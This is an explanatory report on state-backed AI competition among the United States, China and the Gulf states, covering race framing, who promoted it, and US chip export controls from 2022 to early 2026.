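# State-backed AI competition between the United States, China and the Gulf states: motives, money and the race framing

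## What does it mean to say that states race for AI?

In state-backed competition over artificial intelligence (AI), governments use public money, trade rules and diplomacy to try to gain wealth, security or influence from AI. The United States and China are the largest competitors. The Gulf monarchies, chiefly the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, invest in AI, host data centres and buy chips. American leaders tend to call the contest a race. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race", and its opening sentence, which the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance".

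Race framing describes AI development as a contest between nations that one will win and the others will lose. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that people used the phrase "AI race" for years without settling whether they meant a struggle for world domination or one more economic rivalry, and people still mix the two meanings.

### Who takes part

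In the United States, private firms build the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The federal government influences these firms by licensing chip exports, buying software for the armed forces, deciding how much safety regulation the firms face and bargaining for them abroad. So a good part of what officials describe as a race between countries is commercial rivalry between American companies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

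Companies also carry out much of China's effort. The party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, sets goals and steers money. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and start-ups including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu build the models, and Huawei is the leading Chinese chipmaker. Most of these model builders give away their best models as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours explains in *China's AI runs on American chips*. This has made Chinese models popular abroad but has also made it hard for the firms to earn much from them.

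The Gulf states have far fewer people than the United States or China, but they have plenty of energy and a great deal of money to invest. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in October 2017, five years before ChatGPT, according to Middle East AI News's *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption*. It now wants AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to help deliver half of its federal services within two years, according to The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026). Gulf investors include sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, such as Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the Qatar Investment Authority.

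### What a frontier model needs

Training a frontier model and running it for users takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. The chip supply depends on a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most sought-after chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026), a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, contrasts AI with oil, where a country that falls out with one exporter can buy from another. It finds that several layers of the AI supply chain have only one or two sellers and no near-term substitute. A government with authority over such a seller can cut off a rival's supply through export controls, which require a government licence to sell chips, chipmaking tools or models abroad. The United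 States has used such controls against China on a large scale since October 2022.

Electricity is much harder for an outsider to withhold, and it determines how fast a country can build. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. American firms, meanwhile, warn of an energy bottleneck at home. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns against reading too much into such totals. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but it does not produce the advanced chips and memory that China lacks. The Gulf states can offer energy and sites to firms that have the chips but need somewhere to run them.

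By Chan's figures, Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, whereas Alibaba plans to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. Gaps of this size leave room for sovereign capital, money that a state invests through funds, banks or companies it owns or directs. The state may want a financial return, a data centre on its own soil, early access to the technology or goodwill in Washington, and outsiders often struggle to tell which. *AI and Grand Strategy*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends economic networks of states, firms and sovereign wealth funds as a substitute for traditional approaches to military alliances.

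AI researchers can choose where to work, so governments compete for them with visas, salaries and research posts. The United States relies heavily on researchers from China. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, and that Chinese talent made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. An American visa restriction aimed at China would therefore also harm American laboratories.

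Dependence on foreign suppliers has made "sovereign AI" a popular goal. The term refers to AI capacity that a state can run and govern without another state's permission, though governments disagree about how much capacity is enough. For example, the Emirati state may own a data centre in Abu Dhabi, its power station and the models inside, but still need an American licence for the next shipment of Nvidia chips. Späth argues that sovereignty requires control over every layer of the chain, and concludes that practically no state outside the United States and China could achieve this, however much it spent. He thinks most governments can only choose a form of "managed dependency" by deciding whom to rely on, for what, and on which terms. He adds that this may be enough, since open models have so far caught up with the frontier within months.

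### Four prizes under one name

Suppose a government did have the chips, the power, the money and the people. It would still have to decide what it was trying to win. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, separate the contest over invention from those over military use, economic use and the world's technical infrastructure. (They add a "race to the bottom" on safety, which they want both countries to avoid.)

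The prize that gets the most attention is being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, or superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Both thresholds are blurry. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) pointed out that no two companies or experts share a definition of "smart". Official usage has since blurred the terms further. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) notes that the White House now applies "superintelligence" to the AI it discusses with Beijing. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests breadth of application more than a momentous event. A government that claimed to have reached either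 threshold first would have to persuade others of where that threshold lay.

States can also race to sell the technology that the world runs on. Kahl and Mitre quote a test for winning from David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that’s winning." The stack includes everything from chips and data centres to models and technical standards. This test measures market share, which a country can win without having the most capable model. Chinese open-weight models already compete well for market share. Chan told Congress that they had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of such models, and that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on one of them.

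These two goals lead to opposite chip policies. If the race is decided by who reaches AGI first, it makes sense to deny China every advanced chip, but if market share decides it, each refused sale helps Huawei. Both camps speak of winning the race, so that phrase alone is not enough for an official to decide whether to grant an export licence. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for tighter controls because he fears China might build powerful AI first. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" when he defended chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

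Military advantage depends on how armed forces use AI. Späth reports that a Pentagon system called Maven helped planners select over 1,000 targets within 24 hours during the American campaign against Iran in February 2026. A country could have the best laboratories and still gain little military advantage if its armed forces were slow to buy software. Kahl and Mitre think the United States runs that risk, because its security agencies lack early access to the newest models and China's party-state obliges civilian firms to serve the military.

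The fourth prize is diffusion, the spread of AI use through a country's own economy. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) calls this a marathon and argues that American security circles have trained for a sprint. In Chan's reading, Chinese planners put their main effort into diffusion, with an "AI Plus" programme that aims to get AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices rather than to reach AGI.

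A country can lead in one of these contests and trail badly in another. The writer Dan Wang estimates in The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of China's. Yet the United States ranks only 21st in the world for AI adoption, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. In the second quarter of 2026, about 33 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI, compared with 73.3 per cent in the UAE, whose own models are not among the frontier leaders. Both figures come from Microsoft's index, as reported by the Emirati newspaper البيان in *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*.

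The index is crude because it counts everyone aged 15 to 64 who used an AI product during the period, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as someone who runs a factory with it. A ranking by depth of use may be different. Many observers believe that China leads the United States in putting AI to work, but in November 2026 Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of an article in the American journal of that name, disputed this. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. Small Chinese hospitals that tried to adopt DeepSeek found they had no information systems to supply it with data.

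### Race, arms race or ordinary competition

A race in the plain sense has a finish line and a winner. The Action Plan likens AI competition to the space race, and Arbel and Tokson accept that the word "race" may have suited that contest, which had a clear finish in the Moon landing. They see nothing comparable in AI, where a leader's discoveries soon reach its rivals. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, but said little about the method. The release still showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later.

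Economic competition has no finish line, and several competitors can prosper at once. Arbel and Tokson describe commercial AI as this kind of competition. Customers switch between models for price and convenience, and AI products show few network effects, which make a service such as a telephone system more valuable as more people join it. They admit that the evidence on lasting market power is mixed. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, expects a more lasting advantage. He told an Axios event that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world", and rails are expensive to replace once laid. Much of the argument over market share depends on how easily customers can leave.

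In an arms race, two states build up their strength because each fears what the other's build-up will allow it to do. There need not be a finish line, and neither side has to want a war. Scholars of international relations explain this with the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Neither government can see the other's intentions, so each plans for the worst, which the other takes as further evidence of hostility. Both may end up spending more and feeling less secure.

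AI lends itself to this because the same product often has both civilian and military uses. The Maven system that picked targets in Iran ran partly on Claude, Anthropic's commercial chatbot. A foreign government that sees a large data centre being built cannot easily tell what it is for.

The chip trade shows something close to a race. American officials defend export controls as a way to keep American technology out of China's armed forces. Chan testified that the controls of 2022 and 2023 sent "shockwaves" through the party-state and pushed it to seek self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain. Liu and Widder compared how each side then talked about DeepSeek, which had trained its R1 model on less powerful Nvidia chips built to comply with the American rules. A House of Representatives committee treated the model as evidence that the controls leaked, and so as a reason for more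 of them. Chinese state media treated it as proof that the blockade had failed and that pressure only drives Chinese firms to innovate.

Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that talk of a race can itself create a security dilemma. This is plausible but hard to prove, because the governments had other reasons to distrust each other. A security dilemma is also a tragic misunderstanding between states that mainly want to be safe, so the concept fits less well if one state really does seek "global dominance" and its rival is right to be alarmed.

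The contest would have a real finish line if a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who expect this to happen. They expect AI systems to become able to do most AI research themselves, after which progress would compound and even a small lead would keep widening. The leader would use its lead to develop new weapons, missile defences and cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation. It could then disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and halt their AI programmes by threat or by force. They also assume that the leader would stay in control of its own superintelligence.

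Critics dispute almost every step of the argument for a decisive advantage. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with hardware, industrial capacity and electricity as the bottlenecks, and they note that many of China's nuclear systems are not on any network that a cyberattack could reach. Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, says he doubts the decisive advantage but not AI itself, and prefers to talk of winning "the AI future". The atomic bomb is also an awkward precedent, because the United States alone had it from 1945 to 1949 and did not stop the Soviet programme. Believers can answer that AI, unlike the bomb, could improve its own design. Späth accepts the idea of a race for the United States and China, though for no other country, and calls their contest "first-past-the-post".

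Even a state with such an advantage would have to use it to make its victory last. Arbel and Tokson write that it could conquer its competitor, destroy the competitor's ability ever to do AI research, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues cite, hopes for a milder outcome, in which the United States, once it is clearly going to win, offers China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence. He expects China to accept because it would have no other option, so his proposal also depends on force.

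## Who first called AI a national race, and why did the idea spread?

No one knows who first called AI a national race, but journalists wrote about AI as a contest between rivals some years before Washington made it policy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles for its study *Mainframes* and found that the share of AI coverage using competitive language peaked in 2015. The idea's spread among American officials is easier to date, because they and the companies that lobbied them repeatedly cited the same few documents and events.

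### From China's plan to a presidential slogan

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, American technology and defence circles took notice immediately. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote that the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a contest that mattered at least as much as the space race. Computer Says Maybe, a podcast about the politics of technology, dates the start of the race to the Chinese plan. CSET's figures suggest that talk of a race began earlier, at least in the press. But the plan gave American officials a rival government's written goal and deadline, which press coverage could not.

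In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The remark was easy to quote and explicitly presented AI as a prize that brings dominance.

Also in 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was only a "sales pitch".

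The argument reached the public in 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to try to win over the Chinese government, but now he warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind competitors who worked under different rules.

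The language became more combative in the same year. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 Wired article. According to that article, talk of a new arms race was already pervasive in American media by midsummer. Chinese leaders used competitive language too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping's order, at a study session on 31 October 2018, to take "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies".

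Congress had meanwhile set up a National Security Commission on AI under Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Many of its members came from the industry. In its final report in 2021, the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the armed forces and commercial AI firms, and tighter export controls on chipmaking tools. Some of its staff later took these ideas into government. According to a WIRED account cited by Transformer, Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among the officials behind the chip controls of October 2022. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

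Up to this point, most people who spoke of an AI race had meant military or commercial rivalry. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some of Joe Biden's advisers began to fear that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a decisive strategic advantage. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner set out these fears in a long series of essays, "Situational Awareness", which warned that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes that line and describes the work as reportedly influential in American policy circles. That summer Altman made a similar case to general readers in The Washington Post, where he asked for huge investment in infrastructure and presented the future of AI as a choice between American and Chinese control.

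Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, turned the idea into a formal proposal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the commission's request for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Seven years earlier, Altman had reportedly said that China had such a project.

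DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The next day Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". David Sacks said R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". Many Americans had assumed China was well behind in AI, so people who already believed in a race saw a capable Chinese model as their best evidence yet.

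By then both parties used this language. Biden had insisted in his farewell address a few days earlier that America, not China, must lead in AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said much the same. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 Trump dismissed calls for regulation and declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

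### What researchers found when they studied the talk

CSET's *Mainframes* examined articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the American defence site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. It counted a passage as competitive if the passage described AI development as a race between two or more actors, which could be armies, countries or companies. "Arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" all qualified. It then sorted each use by purpose. Most writers used the language to explain the state of the world, but a growing share wanted either to spur action or to criticise the language itself.

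The Americans who most often used the race framing to spur action came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, the most frequent users were in the French and Russian governments. China's government is missing from that list, but this proves little because a search of three English-language outlets would rarely pick up Chinese officials addressing their own public.

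Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then compared the competition story with three others: killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush. Competition was the most common of the four, with 1,702 occurrences, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three together. Even then, it featured in only 1.3 per cent of articles about AI, and more than 95 per cent used none of the four.

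Much of that 1.3 per cent may have had nothing to do with China. The software looked for "AI" within 20 characters of words such as "battle", "rivalry" or "arms race", so it also picked up articles about companies competing for customers. The articles mentioned Google more than any other organisation. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, was the largest single source, with 380 of the 1,702 occurrences. At least until 2020, the American press was not obsessed with beating China at AI, so the volume of coverage cannot explain why officials took up the idea.

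The consistency with which companies described AI as a race may explain more of the idea's spread. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, compared 300,000 words about AI from politicians, civil servants, companies, advocates, academics and members of the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. People from industry consistently described AI as a journey that is also a race, using the same logic each time, while advocates and academics used many different metaphors without settling on one. A legislator who listened to both sides would have heard a more consistent account from the companies than from their critics.

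*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of transcripts from Congress's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as an assumption speakers shared. The investor Ian Hogarth coined the term in 2018 for the way AI sharpens tension between states, and the analysis extends it to claims that AI upholds a nation's values. Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, agreed that "something needs to be done" but cautioned the committee against regulations like those China had adopted. Testimony like his presents China more as an example to avoid than as a competitor to beat, and either view can support an argument for lighter rules.

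*When the Chips Are Down* (2026) focuses on the companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote the unpublished paper with his colleagues Lu, Snell and Hashim, and Transformer drew on it for its article. According to Transformer, the paper compares what technology firms and investors said about China from 2017 to 2025, in advertisements, policy papers and testimony, with the policies those firms wanted at the time. The statements often match the policies closely. But a history of this kind collects the occasions when firms invoked China, so it does not show how often the same firms lobbied without doing so, or what Washington would have done if they had kept quiet.

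A review by He and Heeks covers 62 publications that used the phrase "AI cold war" and appeared by 2024, along with policy papers from government agencies, commissions and think tanks. Some writers accept the phrase, citing military investment on both sides and AI's dual civilian and military uses. Critics reply that it exaggerates China's strength, serves technology firms and defence contractors, and does damage by pushing both countries towards militarisation and discouraging joint research. Several cite the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the first Cold War, when American officials made policy on inflated estimates of Soviet forces. The review lays out the arguments well, but it is not a reliable measure of how many specialists hold each view. People who believe in the contest tend to call it a race or a competition, so a search for "AI cold war" probably over-represents sceptics.

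*Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) argues that the arms-race rhetoric relies on an old myth of a "clash of civilizations" between West and East, and on older stereotypes of Asians as a technological menace. McInerney compares the rhetoric with American alarm about Japan in the 1980s, when anti-Asian violence rose. The researchers He and Heeks connect her argument with the China Initiative, a federal campaign against espionage that critics accused of racial profiling. Some Chinese-American scientists grew afraid enough to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants. McInerney's interpretation of the language does not settle whether the rivalry is real, because a government can describe a real rival in racist terms.

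### Who stood to gain

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the strongest claim about where the race narrative came from. Rendall and colleagues quote his view that people associated with the United States constructed and promoted it almost entirely by themselves. He disputes the belief that the United States and China are racing towards a decisive strategic advantage, but does not deny that they compete.

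Those who promoted the race stood to gain in different ways, some of them from lighter regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, finds that since the mid-2010s industry figures have invoked the race with China mainly when they faced the threat of regulation. They used it to oppose a federal data protection law and, in 2022, a package of antitrust reforms. OpenAI has argued that a generous reading of copyright law, which would let it train models on other people's work, is a matter of national security. In its submission to the Trump administration on the AI Action Plan, the company mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal.

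Others wanted government business. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Scale AI won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Observers cited by He and Heeks say that Schmidt warned Washington about China while pursuing connections and investment opportunities in the Chinese AI industry. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after he published his essays. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which he had urged the country to build.

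These people found a receptive audience in Congress. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, thinks that competition with China is close to the only argument that can still win both parties' support for spending, and that supporters of climate spending learned to use it too. She says that over the two years before she wrote, the AI laboratories changed their message from benefits for all humanity to a contest between nations, as they came to want more from the government.

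The idea also spread because people could use it to support opposing positions. Companies on either side of almost any dispute could claim to be helping the country win, as could the officials who disagreed about chip exports. Nvidia, which lost a large market because of the export controls, called them "misguided" and said that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world.

### Does the interest discredit the claim?

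A speaker's interest is a reason to check what he says, but it doesn't make the statement false. Wang would have wanted a contract whether or not China was outspending the United States, so his motive is not evidence about Chinese budgets. People with an interest also often believe what they say. Someone convinced that China threatens the free world may well start a company to arm free countries, or a fund that profits if he is right. Werner, who dislikes the race framing, concludes from the early writings of Altman and of Anthropic's Dario Amodei that both men sincerely saw AI as winner-take-all. Altman's reported 2017 pitch is harder to excuse as sincere belief, because he made a factual claim about a secret Chinese project to officials whose job was to know of such things, and at least one of them was unconvinced. However, that is one official's judgement, and we have it only at third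 hand.

The same test applies to the critics. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author was a resident journalist. Hashim, who co-wrote the underlying paper with the author, edits Transformer. The article discloses these ties and reports that the same foundation funded CSET and RAND, which it lists among the institutions that shaped Biden's policy of containing China. It also reports that the foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. So some of the race's promoters and some of its critics have had the same funder. The money did not dictate their conclusions. CSET warned in *Mainframes* that the arms race story "obscures more than it reveals", and RAND has argued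 that Washington is running the wrong race.

Many people who spoke of a race did not profit from it, which weakens the case that industry invented the idea. Cantwell and Cruz did not sell chips, and Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford before he entered government. The controls that he and his colleagues designed cost Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle a great deal, as the AI Now Institute acknowledges when it calls the race a "double-edged sword" for the industry. Amodei is a weaker example of someone speaking against his own interests, because the tight controls he supports put him at odds with Nvidia but also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Few executives in this record argued plainly against their own companies' profits, but many officials and researchers who spoke of a race had no such profits at stake.

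China's own conduct is the strongest evidence against the view that Americans made the story up. Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI, and Xi told officials to take the high ground. Chinese military experts quoted by He and Heeks call AI-enabled combat "a focal point in major power competition". Zeng, a scholar included in their review, argues that China's central government has presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. Beijing does, however, reject the term "new cold war" as a smear.

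None of this evidence shows that China was racing towards AGI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is better supported on this point. American researchers, executives and officials developed the belief that one country would reach AGI first and then dominate the rest, and they attributed that belief to Beijing on thin evidence. American speakers then cited China's documented wish to lead in AI as proof that it was racing to build superintelligence, though no documents showed this.

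Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can contribute to a security dilemma. If so, repeating the claim that China was racing may have helped make it true. Werner points out that Chinese leaders have every reason to speed up if they believe what American laboratories tell Washington, that the loser will live in permanent subjection. China could therefore have started racing for AGI some years after 2017, when Altman reportedly described a Chinese race that did not yet exist, partly because so many Americans had prepared for one.

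## What does the United States want from winning?

Donald Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" did not define winning. Officials in Washington have pursued two goals. Most of Joe Biden's advisers wanted to keep China from building the most powerful AI first, so they withheld chips from it. Trump's advisers have mostly wanted the rest of the world to build on American chips, models and software, so they have looked for ways to sell them. The Trump administration has not pursued this goal consistently. In 2026 it allowed sales to China of chips that Biden had refused to license, then wrote a rule on rented chips that was stricter than any Biden enforced.

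### Holding China back

The export controls of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the Commerce Department that issues export licences, wrote them and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Officials had military reasons for the controls from the start, and the fear that China might reach AGI first became another reason after ChatGPT was released.

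Someone with that fear will look for something China needs and cannot soon replace. Advanced chips fit best, because American law can reach the few firms that supply them. Even a temporary shortage could matter if the next few years were decisive.

In 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic described how allied countries could use a lead in AI. Under his "entente strategy", which he credited to a RAND draft, the allies would build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits in exchange for becoming liberal democracies. States that refused would face a superior military equipped with AI.

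Chips can also reach China through other countries, and Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to prevent this. It extended licensing to most of the world and sorted countries into tiers, so that close allies could buy almost freely, most others faced quotas, and China stayed shut out. It also restricted exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed models. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says the rule was also meant to give countries that accepted security conditions access to the best American models and the large clusters of chips needed to train them. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

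### Selling the American stack

Several of Trump's advisers do not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, called the idea that it is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. If AGI is not close, the United States has less reason to give up chip sales in order to delay China briefly. David Sacks measured victory by market share, including in China. He preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips, rather than China having every reason to make its own.

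Countries that buy the American AI stack may find it hard to switch to another supplier. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay critical of Trump's policy, cites the technology policy expert Marietje Schaake on the "powerful lock-in effects" that follow once AI is part of a country's infrastructure and defence. Schaake meant this as a warning to buyers, but the same effects give American officials who want lasting influence a reason to sell early.

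The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made this government policy. It called for less regulation, faster construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI, above all by the Pentagon. It also proposed exporting hardware and services to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". An executive order issued alongside it told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to assemble complete packages, from chips to models and applications, for foreign buyers. The government licensed large chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia on the same reasoning.

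Yet the plan also aims to "prevent our adversaries from using our innovations to their own ends", which is hard to reconcile with selling chips to China. Even chip sellers accept some limits. At a summit in Washington in September 2025, Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's rival AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips "should be export controlled", then spoke of the opportunity to sell an American stack abroad.

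### How a chip control works

Chip controls are based on a performance threshold. BIS scores each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is nearly 16,000. Since October 2023 the main threshold for data-centre chips has been 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips with high performance relative to their area.

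A chip above the threshold needs a licence if it is going to a restricted country or buyer. Before November 2026, about 40 countries were restricted, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Companies whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China needed a licence wherever they were, so a Chinese firm could not avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary abroad.

BIS then reviews the application under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial" it normally refuses, whereas under "case-by-case review" it weighs the particular sale. Officials can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, even if the threshold stays the same.

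The seller also has to find out who will use the chips. It breaks the law if it knowingly ships them to a forbidden user, and it cannot protect itself by failing to ask. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), since November BIS has presumed that the supplier knew of a prohibited use if a data centre will not provide information about its customers.

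Diversion happens when chips end up with someone other than the buyer named on the paperwork, such as when a company in a third country resells them to China. Phenomenal World puts the Chinese black market in such chips at $1 billion. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several agencies, including his own, wanted to add Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, to a list of suspected smugglers, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning about the company in May.

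A Chinese company can also rent chips instead of buying them. If it pays a data centre in Malaysia for time on Nvidia chips, no chip crosses a border. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity this way was not an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP. According to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, whereas frontier developers train on tens of thousands.

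National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how the rule closes obvious loopholes. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot split the work between them to stay under the limit. Access through a middleman also counts. The rule covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such companies, and operators already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those suggesting products or videos. It also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer has an American parent and the exporter reports each month.

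The same rule formally repealed Biden's Diffusion Rule, though both were attempts to control American chips in third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual credit as a sign that the agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

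### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, cutting its performance to meet Biden's export limits. The chip remained good at inference, which means running a finished model for users. The Commerce Department blocked it anyway in April 2025. Trump dropped the ban in July after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, personally lobbied him. Security experts and officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

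Lutnick said on television that the purpose was to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World, the remark angered officials in Beijing, where talk of foreigners and addiction recalls the opium trade. They told Chinese developers to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether.

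Trump went further in December 2025, saying after a meeting with Xi Jinping that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by changing how license applications for chips of that class are handled, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

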